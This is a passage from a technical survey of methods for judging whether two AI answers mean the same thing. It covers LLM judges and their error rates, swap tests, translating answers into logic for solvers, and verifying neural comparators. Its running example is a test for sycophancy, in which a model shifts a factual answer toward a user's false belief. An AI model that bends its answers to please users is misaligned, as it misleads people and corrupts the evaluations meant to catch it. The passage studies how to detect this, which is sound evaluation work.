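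They tested the judges on 164 pairs from 32 papers. Some scientists in the study had listed comments by an AI reviewer that no other reviewer had made, and these supplied 94 dissimilar pairs. The research team matched other comments by hand to make 70 similar ones. GPT-5.4 gave the following verdicts:

| | GPT-5.4 returned "similar" | GPT-5.4 returned "not similar" |
|---|---|---|
| 70 similar pairs | 61 | 9 |
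| 94 dissimilar pairs | 3 | 91 |

Its sensitivity to differences was therefore 96.8% and its specificity 87.1%. (Kim and colleagues swap these two terms because they count a similar pair as the positive case.) With so few pairs, the true rates are uncertain. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false same rate of up to about 9%, and nine in 70 with a false different rate of about 6% to 23%.

GPT-5.4 was right on 92.7% of the pairs, and five other judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 89.0% to 92.7%. The 164 pairs are too few to show which judge is most accurate. Two embedding models reached only 77.4% and 80.5%, even though Kim and colleagues tuned their thresholds on the same pairs. This gap between judges and embedding models is much wider than the few points between McCabe and colleagues' classifier and their best embedding threshold. The reason is probably that McCabe and colleagues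 compared short factual answers, while two comments in Kim and colleagues' set can discuss the same figure in similar words but object to different things.

Accuracy also depended on how fine the distinctions were. With all four labels, GPT-5.4 was right on 83.5% of the pairs. A specification that distinguished all four cases would lead to roughly twice as many errors as one that distinguished only whether two comments made the same criticism.

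Most of the dissimilar pairs were easy to judge, because in 67 of the 94 the two comments concerned different parts of the paper. In the other 27, the comments shared a target but said different things about it. B and D resemble those 27, since they answer the same question and differ in one crucial detail. The 96.8% may therefore overstate how well the judge would catch a change of answer under pressure from a user. Kim and colleagues also picked GPT-5.4 because it did best on the four labels, and choosing the best of several judges on the same pairs used to score it slightly inflates the score.

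If a well-behaved model changed its answer in 20 of 1,000 pairs, a judge with these rates would report about 19 real changes and 126 false ones.

Kim and colleagues faced the opposite imbalance, because two comments from different reviewers rarely make the same point. GPT-5.4 judged 6.0% of comment pairs from different human reviewers to be similar, but correcting for the judge's errors lowered the estimate to 3.4%. For pairs from different AI reviewers, the same correction only changed the estimate from 20.7% to 20.9%. The judge's false matches inflated the human estimate much more because similar comments were rarer there. The test set contained no pairs of human comments, so the correction assumes that the judge errs as often on them as on the pairs it was tested on, which Kim and colleagues call plausible but untested.

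### Errors in both directions

Gupta and Joshi's review gives a more mixed picture than the figures so far, which suggest that model judges err mainly by being too strict. It covers the verifiers that score a model's responses during training, where a false same means accepting a wrong answer.

| Verifier | Test data | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model as verifier | MATH-500, competition problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
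| A rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | answers with artificially corrupted negatives | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The first and third rows come from different studies with different data, so the table can't be used to rank the verifiers. It does show that model judges have no typical error rate. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model, a network trained to score answers, and its errors are more about correctness than about whether two texts match. The wrong answers in its test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than models' own mistakes, so the 2.0% figure could underestimate its errors in real use.

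Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers, with exceptions, and that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Accuracy also falls on hard items, by about 20 points for general language models and 8 for the best systems. One verifier that had no reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

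The 33.6% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect agreement that Chandak and colleagues found on problems from the same collection, even with a very small matching model. A weaker model, a looser prompt or the lack of a clean reference could each explain part of the gap. To find out which result applies to a new judge, a tester has to measure that judge on pairs like those in the planned test.

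A judge that labels a third of differing pairs "same" is nearly useless for a certificate, since a model that changed its answer every time would still pass on a third of the pairs. Such a judge also makes differences between models harder to detect. If it labels 83.8% of matching pairs and 33.6% of differing pairs "same", the two rates are only about 50 points apart. When a new version of a model keeps its answer 10 points less often than the old one, the share of pairs labeled "same" then falls by only about 5 points, which a small test could miss.

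### Swapping the answers and repeating the run

When a judge decides whether two answers are the same, its verdict should not depend on the order in which it receives them. This is a relational specification for the judge itself. R holds when two inputs contain the same question and the same two answers in opposite orders, and S holds when the verdicts are equal. Because each verdict is a single label, the tester can check S without error by exact match and needs no second judge.

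Order effects are familiar from judges that pick the better of two answers, which can favour one position. A sameness judge has no winner to pick, so figures from that setting do not carry over, and a tester should measure the effect directly. The swap test needs no human labels, yet it sets a floor under the judge's error rate. Let s be the share of pairs whose verdict flips when the answers trade places. Whatever the right label of a flipped pair is, one of its two verdicts is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in the two orders, then

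$$e_1 + e_2 \ge s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{s}{2}.$$

A judge that flips its verdict on 4% of pairs is wrong at least 2% of the time on average, because one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong. It may still be wrong even if it never flips, since a judge that answers "same" for every pair would be perfectly consistent.

The swap test makes sense only if the prompt defines a symmetric relation, and Chandak and colleagues' prompt does not. Under that prompt, a judge can accept A when B is the reference but reject B when A is the reference, and still be following its instructions. Lu and colleagues' prompt treats the two answers alike, so any change in verdict after a swap is an error, although their benchmark always puts the tested model's answer first.

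Running a one-way prompt in both directions gives a symmetric rule. Requiring a match in both runs amounts to the two-way entailment test, while requiring a match in only one is the looser rule under which "1914" matched two conflicting dates. If the prompt is already symmetric, running it with the answers in both orders and requiring "same" each time lowers the rate of false sames and raises the rate of false differents, which is the cautious choice for a certificate. Someone who has to read every reported difference may prefer to report only pairs judged different in both runs.

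A judge can also be checked for reflexivity and transitivity, the other two conditions for an equivalence relation. A failure of transitivity can come from the prompt instead of the judge. Under the 1% rule, for example, 1914 matches 1930 and 1930 matches 1946, but 1914 does not match 1946.

Repeating the run in the same order is a separate test that measures how often verdicts change by chance. Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, but still list as a limitation that a model judge is less deterministic than a set of rules. Batch effects on a shared server can also change a judge's verdict. Both published prompts have the judge write its reasoning before the verdict, so one changed word early in the reasoning could lead to a different conclusion. If repeated runs disagree on 2% of pairs and swapped runs on 5%, noise accounts for roughly 2 of the 5 percentage points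 and order for the other 3.

A majority vote over several runs reduces noise. If a judge errs at random in 5% of its runs, the majority of three runs errs in about 0.7%. Voting doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as treating years as measurements. Using several different models has limited benefit because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

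### Judges in tests with paired prompts

Some real tests closely follow the form of a relational specification but check for something other than sameness of meaning. In 2024, OpenAI studied how a chatbot's replies change when only the user's name changes. In 2025, Anthropic studied political even-handedness using paired prompts from opposing sides. Both used a language model as the judge, but the two designs require different things of it.

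In a name-swap test, R holds when two prompts are identical except for the name. Requiring replies with the same meaning would be too strict, since many open requests have several good replies and a model may choose a different one each time. For example, if Emily and James each ask which careers suit someone who likes birds, the model might suggest veterinary nursing to Emily and wildlife research to James. Both replies are sensible, and this one pair doesn't show that the name caused the difference, because Emily might have received the other reply on a second try.

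A control group of reply pairs given to the same name accounts for both the model's natural variation and the judge's mistakes in calling equivalent replies different, much as a second run of each prompt accounts for natural variation in string comparison. If the judge returns "different" for 30% of the pairs with different names and 28% of the pairs with the same name, the name accounts for about 2 percentage points. This assumes that the judge errs equally often in both groups, which may not hold if it sees the names, since it may have the same associations with them as the tested model. The tester can remove names from the replies and put the two replies in random order.

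Because the test is for stereotyping, the judge must also decide whether a difference in meaning follows the names in a stereotyped direction, as it does in Emily's and James's replies. People disagree about that more readily than about whether 1914 equals 1915, and a judge's agreement with human raters on factual answers is weak evidence that it will agree with them here.

The two replies to paired political prompts are supposed to differ in meaning. If one user asks for the case for a ban on hunting and another asks for the case against it, a judge of meaning would rightly return "different" every time. The specification requires the replies to match in features such as depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help. A model that writes four careful paragraphs for one side and two hedged sentences for the other violates this requirement.

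The judge can grade each reply separately for such features or compare the two replies directly. With separate grades, the order of the replies doesn't matter, and counting replies with equal grades as the same gives an equivalence relation, because each reply has one grade. But a coarse scale can give both hunting essays a 4 out of 5 even if one is clearly better. Direct comparison lets the judge notice smaller differences, but the order may influence the verdict, so the tester has to run the swap test. With either method, the judge's own politics can affect its judgment, since a model may rate an argument it finds persuasive as better written.

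## Translating both answers into logic

No program can compare the meanings of two sentences exactly, but a program can compare two formulas exactly. If both answers can be written as formulas, the comparison becomes a mathematical problem with a definite solution. The method has three steps:

1. The tester fixes a vocabulary, which is a list of variables, each with a type (such as whole number or true/false) and a short description of its meaning.
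2. A language model reads each answer together with its question and writes a formula that uses only those variables.
3. A solver searches for values of the variables that make one formula true and the other false.

The solver is usually an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that determines whether any values satisfy a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic. Write φ_a and φ_b for the two formulas and C for background facts, such as that months run from 1 to 12. The solver checks

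$$C \wedge \varphi_a \wedge \neg\varphi_b \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \wedge \varphi_b \wedge \neg\varphi_a,$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If no values satisfy either line, the formulas are equivalent, and this is a proof that covers every possible assignment. If some values do satisfy one of them, the solver returns those values, called a witness, which show exactly where the formulas part. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, apply this test to the safety rules of a dialysis machine. It is the two-way entailment test with a solver in place of the classifier. (A solver can also run out of time, which a cautious tester would count as "different".)

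### The vocabulary sets the grain

For the passenger pigeon, suppose the vocabulary has three whole numbers, for the day, month and year of the death. Answer A ("on 1 September 1914") becomes day = 1 ∧ month = 9 ∧ year = 1914, and answer B ("1914") becomes year = 1914. Every date that satisfies A's formula also satisfies B's, but 2 September 1914 satisfies only B's, so the solver returns "different" with that date as the witness. If the vocabulary contains only the year, both answers become year = 1914 and the solver returns "same".

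Neither vocabulary can express doubt, so the closest translation of C ("1914, though the records are uncertain") is year = 1914, which the solver proves equivalent to B. Adding a true/false variable for whether the records are uncertain distinguishes C from B.

| Vocabulary | A and B | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| day, month, year | different | same | different |
| year | same | same | different |
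| year, records uncertain | same | different | different |

How finely a model judge distinguishes answers depends on how it reads its prompt. In a translation into logic, this depends instead on a declared list of names and types that anyone can inspect. For example, "before September" (month < 9) and "no later than August" (month ≤ 8) are equivalent if the tester declares the month a whole number, but not if it is a real number, because 8.5 satisfies only the first.

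Both answers must be translated into the same vocabulary. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three formulas for "Every student passed some exam". One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, one uses a single property "passed some exam", and one adds grades. All three are reasonable. But if a model chose the first for one answer and the second for the other, the solver would return "different" even for two identical sentences, because the symbols would be unrelated. Similar names would not help, because a solver treats a name like "Passed" only as a label. Hall and Eiers therefore put the same list of 85 variables into every prompt.

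Writing that list can involve learned comparisons. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services tool that checks chatbot answers against a company's policy documents. A language model proposes variables for each stretch of a document, and the program then merges variables whose descriptions have similar embeddings. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables. If the program merged "date of booking" with "date of travel", every later comparison would treat the two dates as one, and the solver could not detect the mistake.

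Gaps in the vocabulary cause errors in both directions. When a term is missing, a translator may substitute another, and two translations of the same rule may use different substitutes, which gives a false different. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, found this among the traffic and wildlife rules that their system never translated consistently. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates driving law into a logic of events over time, reports missing vocabulary as the dominant limitation. A translator may also drop whatever it cannot express, as with the doubt in C, which gives a false same. Amazon's service can return the text it failed to translate. A certificate should count any such leftover text as a difference, like a failed extraction, although a pair would then fail even if the only leftover were "Great question!"

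### Errors in the translation

The solver's proof is about the two formulas. It applies to the two answers only if the language model translated both faithfully, which the proof does not establish.

A faulty translation can pass a solver's check. In an example from Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, a translator writes "less than" where the problem requires "greater than". The formula still runs, and the solver reports that some values satisfy it, as it does for the correct formula. This common check is applied to each formula separately, so it doesn't test whether two formulas match. For example, year = 1914 and year = 1915 are both satisfiable. Singh and colleagues prove that a score based only on this verdict does no better than chance on such pairs, because both formulas in a pair have the same verdict and so must get the same score.

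The two-way test separates the flipped formula from the right one. But checking a translation this way requires a correct formula to compare it with, and nobody has one for a reply a chatbot has just written.

If the model mistranslates only one of two matching answers, the formulas will usually differ and the tester gets a false different. A false same requires two different answers to end up with equivalent formulas. The most likely cause is that the model drops the only clause that distinguishes them. The model might also "correct" an answer while translating it. Hall and Eiers warn that models interpret ambiguous wording using the reading most common in their training data, and a translator that did this to a vague concession about 1915 might write year = 1914.

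Hall and Eiers planted 256 single faults in their dialysis rules, and the two-way test caught 249 of them (97.3%), including 62 of 64 wrong values and 60 of 64 altered limits. This is evidence that translating text into logic works well for detecting changed numbers. The conditions were favourable, though, because each rule was a short technical sentence and the vocabulary had been designed for the machine.

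### Translating back again

A round trip can test a translation when there is no correct formula to compare it with. A model turns the text into a formula, turns the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. A solver then compares the two formulas.

Amrollahi and colleagues ran this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first pass, the two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. A repair loop, in which a model identified which of the three translations had failed and redid it, raised the match rate to between 79% and 95%.

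A match doesn't prove the translation faithful, because only the first step uses the original text. Suppose the model translates C into year = 1914, dropping the doubt that C expresses. The back-translation then reads "The bird died in 1914", the second formula is again year = 1914, and the solver finds a match.

Catching such a loss requires comparing the original text with the English translated back from the logic, which is again a comparison of two texts. Amrollahi and colleagues used an entailment classifier for this. Even among rules that passed the solver's check, it labelled about 16% of the back-translated texts as unrelated to the original or contradicting it. Rules that failed the check had this problem 1.4 to 2.5 times as often, so the check is informative. But the 16% includes the classifier's mistakes, and they note that word overlap is known to mislead such classifiers.

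Singh and colleagues found less value in round trips. On 488 translations, they measured how often a check scored a correct translation above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Round trips reached 0.578, while a 27-billion-parameter language model they had trained to judge translations reached 0.950. Relying on that model, however, means trusting a model judge again, at an earlier step.

A model judge can do the English comparison too. Monty, a tool from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), translates programmers' comments on Java code into checkable conditions. It describes each condition in English and has a judge check whether every clause of the description appears in the comment and vice versa. In one example, according to the comment, a list holds the inserted element at the chosen position after an insertion. The judge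 gave two candidate conditions perfect scores, but one of them crashes if the inserted element is "null", Java's marker for no object. The English descriptions didn't mention that case.

Monty found the difference by generating test inputs until the two conditions behaved differently. It can then show the programmer that case and let them choose. With a 32-billion-parameter language model, the procedure raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of comments and from 64% to 85% on another. In these experiments, a program that knew the right answer took the programmer's place. The same idea would help a tester who cannot read formulas, because a solver's witness can be turned into a plain question, such as whether the reply would still be true if the bird had died on 2 September.

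### Agreement among repeated translations

Another check is to translate the same text several times and see whether the formulas agree. Hall and Eiers sampled five translations of each dialysis rule and compared every pair with the solver. For one rule, which gave a temperature range for the dialysis fluid, some translations included both ends of the range, some excluded both, and some included only the upper end. The solver found that the formulas disagreed at 33°C and 40°C. Of the 64 rules, 12 produced more than one formula. After a model reworded those 12 to remove the ambiguity, each produced a single formula. Someone testing a chatbot cannot reword its replies, because that would change what is being tested. If the translations of a reply disagree, the tester has to count the two answers as different or send them to a person.

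Amazon's service has three language models translate each answer into a logical formula. In its strictest setting, it approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the formula follows from the policy. An and colleagues ran it three times on each of 563 answers to questions about documents. They created most of the wrong answers by altering the conditions in right ones.

| | One translation | Three translations must agree |
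|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 1,131) | 317 | 169 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 558) | 27 | 10 |

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4% for the strict setting. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, here 1 − 10/1,689, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Requiring agreement removed almost two thirds of the wrong approvals but also nearly half of the right ones. As a result, the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% with a single translation to 5.6% in the strict setting, which approved 179 answers.

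An and colleagues chose this definition because their customers want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. For a relational specification, the low share of right answers approved (14.9%) matters more, because a comparator that strict would reject most pairs of answers from a perfectly consistent model. The figure doesn't transfer directly to comparing two answers, since it is harder for an answer to follow from a policy than to match another answer, and no person had checked the formal version of the documents. In a small test on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of right answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none.

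Requiring many translations to agree will inevitably miss some matching answers. Suppose a model writes the right formula 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and wrong formulas never match each other. Translating each of two matching answers once then gives "same" 81% of the time. Translating each answer three times and requiring all six formulas to agree lowers this to 53%.

Agreement among translations, like a vote among judges, cannot expose an error they all share, such as losing the doubt in C. Repeating the translation still seems to work better than a round trip. A vote among five samples scored 0.863 in Singh and colleagues' study, compared with 0.578 for round trips, though the vote was tested on a larger set of translations.

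### A fixed grammar in place of a model

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) removes the language model from the check. A model still proposes a formula, but a separate program analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. The program derives every reading that the grammar allows, up to a limit, and turns each into a formula. "Every student saw a teacher", for example, has one reading in which all the students saw the same teacher and one in which they may have seen different ones. The program certifies the proposed formula if a solver finds it equivalent to any of these readings, rejects it if it has searched all the readings and none matches, and abstains if it could not finish the search.

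The program can fail to certify a correct formula. On ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles in simple English, it certified 77.8% of the correct formulas and abstained on the rest. On three other collections it certified all of them. A puzzle has many sentences, and one uncertified sentence is enough to exclude the whole puzzle. When Clark and Katz used the program to filter translations by three small language models, it let through 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, and 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in two other collections. The questions it let through were all answered correctly.

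The certificate means that the formula fits some reading of the sentence, which may not be the one a speaker would intend. On two of the four collections, the program accepted 52 model translations that differed from the reference formula. In five cases the sentence had the form "Some A is not P" and the program certified a formula that means "No A is P". The grammar allows that reading, but hardly anyone would understand the sentence that way. The program can therefore certify two conflicting formulas for the same sentence.

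Clark and Katz also used a language model to help build the checker. Each collection has its own conventions, so the model helped write conversion rules for each one, and Clark and Katz then tested the rules and froze them. The program links words only by spelling and grammatical form, so it treats "died" and "perished" as different predicates. It would presumably abstain on most of a chatbot's reply, because the wording is more varied than in the puzzles, which reuse the same few words and sentence patterns.

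### Any two theorems are equivalent

Whether a solver counts two answers as the same also depends on the background facts C, and including too many of them makes the test worthless. Mathematicians meet this problem when they compare statements in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, using its large library of theorems. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Both can be proved from the library. An implication holds whenever its conclusion is true, so given the library each statement implies the other, and the two are logically equivalent despite being unrelated. The same goes for any two statements provable from the library.

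The pigeon answers fail in the same way if the tester adds the true date of Martha's death to C. Only one date is then possible, so A and B both hold and the solver treats them as equivalent. It also treats "1915" and "1916" as equivalent, because both are impossible. This is the loose relation that matched "Martha died in 1914" with "Paris is in France". But C can't be empty, because "1914" and "the year the First World War began" match only if C contains the year the war began. C should hold the facts needed to interpret the answers, but not the correct answer itself.

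In mathematics, a tester cannot just remove the offending fact, because a capable prover can work it out from the rest of the library. A stronger prover therefore accepts more false matches. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 104 pairs of statements that reviewers had judged to differ in meaning, and had it try to prove each pair equivalent. Under two of four prompts, it produced valid proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 pairs. BEq+, an older program with a much more limited search, accepted only two.

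Their remedy is to restrict which proofs count. Two statements are the same only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other, and there are four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, such as swapping the two halves of an "and";
- rewriting a part with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- changing variables, for example by putting a particular value in place of a general one;
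- weakening the statement, such as dropping one of several claims.

No step proves a statement from scratch, so a chain cannot drop "5 is prime" and start again with a statement about √2. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting relation is an equivalence relation. An auditing program then reads the complete proof that Lean checked rather than the commands that produced it, because a command can mention the other statement without using it. The program rejects any proof that doesn't use the other statement.

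Under the best prompt, the audit accepted 330 of 407 matching pairs (81%). It accepted none of the 104 differing pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The 81% may be somewhat too high, since most of the 104 were sent for human review because Li and colleagues' own programs had failed to match them. With the audit in place, a stronger prover can find more genuine matches without loosening the standard. But some library theorems apply only under certain conditions, and a proof of those conditions can still bring in unrelated facts. Li and colleagues therefore describe an acceptance as evidence, not proof, that two statements have the same meaning. They also compare only the formal statements, so errors in translating the English remain.

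### Which answers suit translation

Translation works best when the tester can list in advance everything an answer might assert, as is often possible with dates, quantities and rules. "Delayed by at least 5 hours" and "delayed by more than 5 hours" differ by only a word or two, and an embedding would hardly separate them, but a solver finds a case where they differ, a flight exactly 5 hours late. It also proves that "within 30 days" and "before day 31" are equivalent if days are whole numbers.

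Advice is much harder to translate. If a variable records whether the reply recommends talking to the landlord, it is true for both "You could try talking to your landlord" and "Talk to your landlord before you do anything else". The translation loses the difference in urgency unless the tester included a variable for it, and the next reply will differ in some other way. A model could invent new variables for each reply, but it would then decide what counts as a difference, which the fixed list was meant to prevent. Opinions have a further problem, because much of what matters in them, such as emphasis and fairness to the other side, isn't a claim that could be true or false.

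Many replies mix the two kinds. The reply that flatters the user and then gives the year as 1914 becomes year = 1914, so the solver matches it with a plain "1914", just as extracting the last line would. A tester can use the solver to compare dates and figures and a model judge to compare the rest, and count the pair as the same only if both return "same". The solver can then detect a changed number, but detecting a change of tone still depends on the judge.

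## What a proof establishes when the comparator is a neural network

A comparator that responds to tone or emphasis has to be trained on examples, because nobody can write a formula for either quality. It can still be used in a formal proof, because a neural network is a fixed series of arithmetic steps that a solver can analyze even if nobody can explain what they mean.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the idea with a self-driving car that must slow down whenever a stop sign appears ahead. To write that rule in logic, one would have to define a stop sign in pixels for every size, angle and position, and anyone who could do that would not need machine learning to recognise one. They propose training a second network, g, that returns "yes" when a picture contains a stop sign. They call g a specification network. If f is the network that drives the car, the rule becomes

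$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

Both sides are now conditions on numbers that a network computes.

### From a rule to a single formula

Xie and colleagues write such rules in a small language called NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language). A rule consists of a condition on the inputs, a list of network runs and a condition on the results. The stop sign rule reads

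$$\{x_1 = x_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\},$$

where ← stores a network's output in a variable. The same network can appear more than once, so the language can also express rules about two runs.

A program then turns each network into a formula by giving every neuron a variable for its output. The most common kind of neuron, a ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. If v₁, …, v_k are the outputs of the previous layer and w₁, …, w_k are the weights, the neuron's output v must satisfy

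$$s = w_1v_1 + \dots + w_kv_k, \qquad s \le 0 \rightarrow v = 0, \qquad s > 0 \rightarrow v = s.$$

Joining the constraints for all neurons of f with "and" gives a formula φ_f, which is true exactly when the variables describe a correct run of f. The same procedure gives φ_g. The whole rule becomes one formula,

$$\psi = (\varphi_{\text{pre}} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_g) \rightarrow \varphi_{\text{post}},$$

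and, as in other proofs about networks, a solver searches for an input that breaks the rule, here by looking for values that satisfy the negation, ¬ψ.

The paper's main theorem mistakenly states that f has the property if and only if ¬ψ is satisfiable. The word should be "unsatisfiable". The theorem's next sentence derives a violating input from any values that satisfy ¬ψ, which makes sense only with that correction. The paper's background section explains the test correctly.

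The solver treats the constraints of f and g alike, so a mistake that g learned in training becomes one of the proof's assumptions. The two networks also have to fit into one query, which solvers did not generally support. Xie and colleagues had to extend the existing solver Marabou to accept several networks at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) still lists as a limitation that VNN-LIB and ONNX, the standard formats for such queries, can refer to only one network.

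### What the solver proved and refuted

Xie and colleagues tested three rules on pictures of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. With different thresholds and five repetitions, this came to 2,200 tasks.

| Rule | Role of the specification network g | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g detects a class, f names that class | detector for one class | refuted, apart from one timeout | proved for every network |
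| If a picture resembles the training data, f is confident about it | network that measures resemblance to the training data | refuted | refuted |
| f and g give nearly the same output | second classifier | refuted | refuted |

By this count, only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to obey the rules, so the many refutations are unsurprising. The networks had one or three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each, and the largest had about 17,000 weights. Each task ran for at most half an hour on a laptop-class processor. Xie and colleagues ran the experiments to show that the method works on existing solvers, and they make no claim about large networks.

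Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic sign networks passed because the pictures were only 16 by 16 pixels. A network can also pass such a rule if g never returns "yes", because then no input can break the rule, and the solver reports a meaningless proof. Anyone who uses a learned detector in the "if" part of a rule should therefore confirm that some realistic input makes it return "yes".

The second rule shows the benefit of a learned condition. Without g, the solver searched all possible pictures for violations and returned what looked like random noise. When g restricted the search to pictures similar to the training data, the counterexamples looked like digits. A similar restriction would help with prompts, since replies to strings that no user would type are of little interest.

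### A comparator as the second network

For the rule against sycophancy, the model f runs twice and the comparator c reads both answers. NESAL's first condition can mention only the inputs of networks, so the link between the answers and the comparator has to go into the last one:

$$\{R(x_1,x_2)\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow f(x_2) \,\wedge\, y_3 \leftarrow c(x_3)\quad \{x_3 = (y_1,y_2) \rightarrow y_3 = \text{same}\}.$$

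The solver looks for two related prompts whose answers lead the comparator to return "different". (The question can be a further input to c.)

A toy example shows how such a proof can succeed even when the model's answer shifts toward a user's false belief. Suppose the model's answer about the passenger pigeon is a single number, 1914 + u/2, where u measures how strongly the user believes in 1915 and runs from 0 to 2. The comparator has learned to return "same" whenever two numbers differ by less than 2. A counterexample would require two values of u whose answers are at least 2 apart, but the answers can differ by at most 1. The solver therefore proves that the comparator returns "same" for every pair of users. The proof is valid, even though the model answers 1914 when u is 0 and 1915 when u is 2.

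*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) describes a similar construction that avoids this problem because its comparator expresses the relation exactly, whereas a trained comparator approximates a relation that nobody has written down. One auxiliary network produces the pairs of inputs, and a second reads the inputs and outputs and returns a number that is zero or more exactly when the rule holds. Boetius and Leue build both by hand. For example, to require that no output changes by more than ε, the second network computes ε minus the largest change, which takes a few simple neurons.

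They also point out that if every two nearby inputs must receive the same label, then all inputs must, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other. A learned relation between prompts can cause the same problem. "When did the last passenger pigeon die?" is close to "When did anyone last see a passenger pigeon?", which is close to "When did anyone last see a wild passenger pigeon?", but the correct answer changes to around 1900 for the last question. If the relation accepts both steps and the comparator distinguishes years, a model that answers all three questions correctly fails. A tester can avoid this by generating the pairs from a template, such as one that pairs a plain question with the same question plus a stated opinion.

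### The bridging premise

Write a ≈ b if two answers are the same in the sense the tester intends, for example if they give the same year with the same confidence. For all related prompts x₁ and x₂, the two claims are

$$\text{proved:}\quad c(f(x_1), f(x_2)) = \text{same}$$

$$\text{wanted:}\quad f(x_1) \approx f(x_2)$$

The step from one to the other needs a further assumption about the comparator:

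$$c(a,b) = \text{same} \;\Rightarrow\; a \approx b \quad\text{for all answers } a \text{ and } b.$$

This is the bridging premise. No solver can check it, because its right-hand side is not a formula. If it were, the tester would put that formula into the specification and drop the comparator. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a similar "embedding gap" between proofs about a neural network and proofs about the ordinary program around it. That gap is easier to close because the missing piece is a lemma, which may be hard to find but can be stated and proved, while the bridging premise can only be tested.

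The proof shows that the comparator returns "same" for every pair of answers that this model gives to these prompts. To conclude that the answers are the same, we only need the comparator to be right about those pairs. But given the proof, assuming that it is right about them amounts to assuming that the answers are the same, which is the claim in question. Evidence that the comparator is right about them therefore has to come from other pairs, which people have labelled, and from some reason to think that the model's answers resemble the answers in those pairs.

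Testing also only estimates an error rate, while the premise allows no exceptions. To be 95% confident that the comparator returns "same" for fewer than 1 in 10,000 differing pairs, a tester needs about 30,000 differing pairs without an error. Most of the comparator studies described so far used a few hundred labelled pairs, and their comparators made errors. Even a perfect score on 30,000 pairs would not justify the word "every" in the certificate.

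Only a false "same" can break the premise, since a false "different" merely blocks the proof. A stricter comparator is therefore safer. If c₁ returns "same" only for pairs that c₂ also accepts, then the premise is true of c₁ whenever it is true of c₂. However, fewer proofs succeed with c₁, because any rule that holds with c₁ also holds with c₂, but the converse can fail. A comparator that always returns "different" satisfies the premise but never allows a proof, and exact match is close to this extreme. Requiring two comparators to agree on "same" also makes the comparison stricter, but it adds a second network to the formula.

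Proofs also have an advantage over ordinary tests, because a wrong certificate requires the comparator to miss every changed answer in the set. If a comparator misses 10% of changed answers at random and the model changes its answer for three pairs of prompts, the chance that the comparator misses all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Random errors are therefore fairly harmless, at least for a model with more than one fault.

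A comparator's average sensitivity reveals little about its systematic errors. A judge that follows the 1% tolerance rule described earlier accepts 1915 in place of 1914 every time, so a model that gives in to every user would pass. A tester who plans a proof needs to know whether the comparator consistently misses any kind of change, such as a shifted year, a dropped "not" or a new doubt.

### Training the comparator separately

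Xie and colleagues foresaw systematic errors. They call it crucial to train a specification network on different data from the network it checks, and they also recommend using a different architecture. They hope the two networks will then make different mistakes.

The hope that a different language model will make different mistakes looks weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models from the second group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. In the first group the figures were 42% and 13%. On those questions, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, so choosing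 a comparator with a different developer and architecture would remove only part of the overlap. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. A tester who looks for an accurate comparator is therefore likely to pick one that shares more of its mistakes with a good model.

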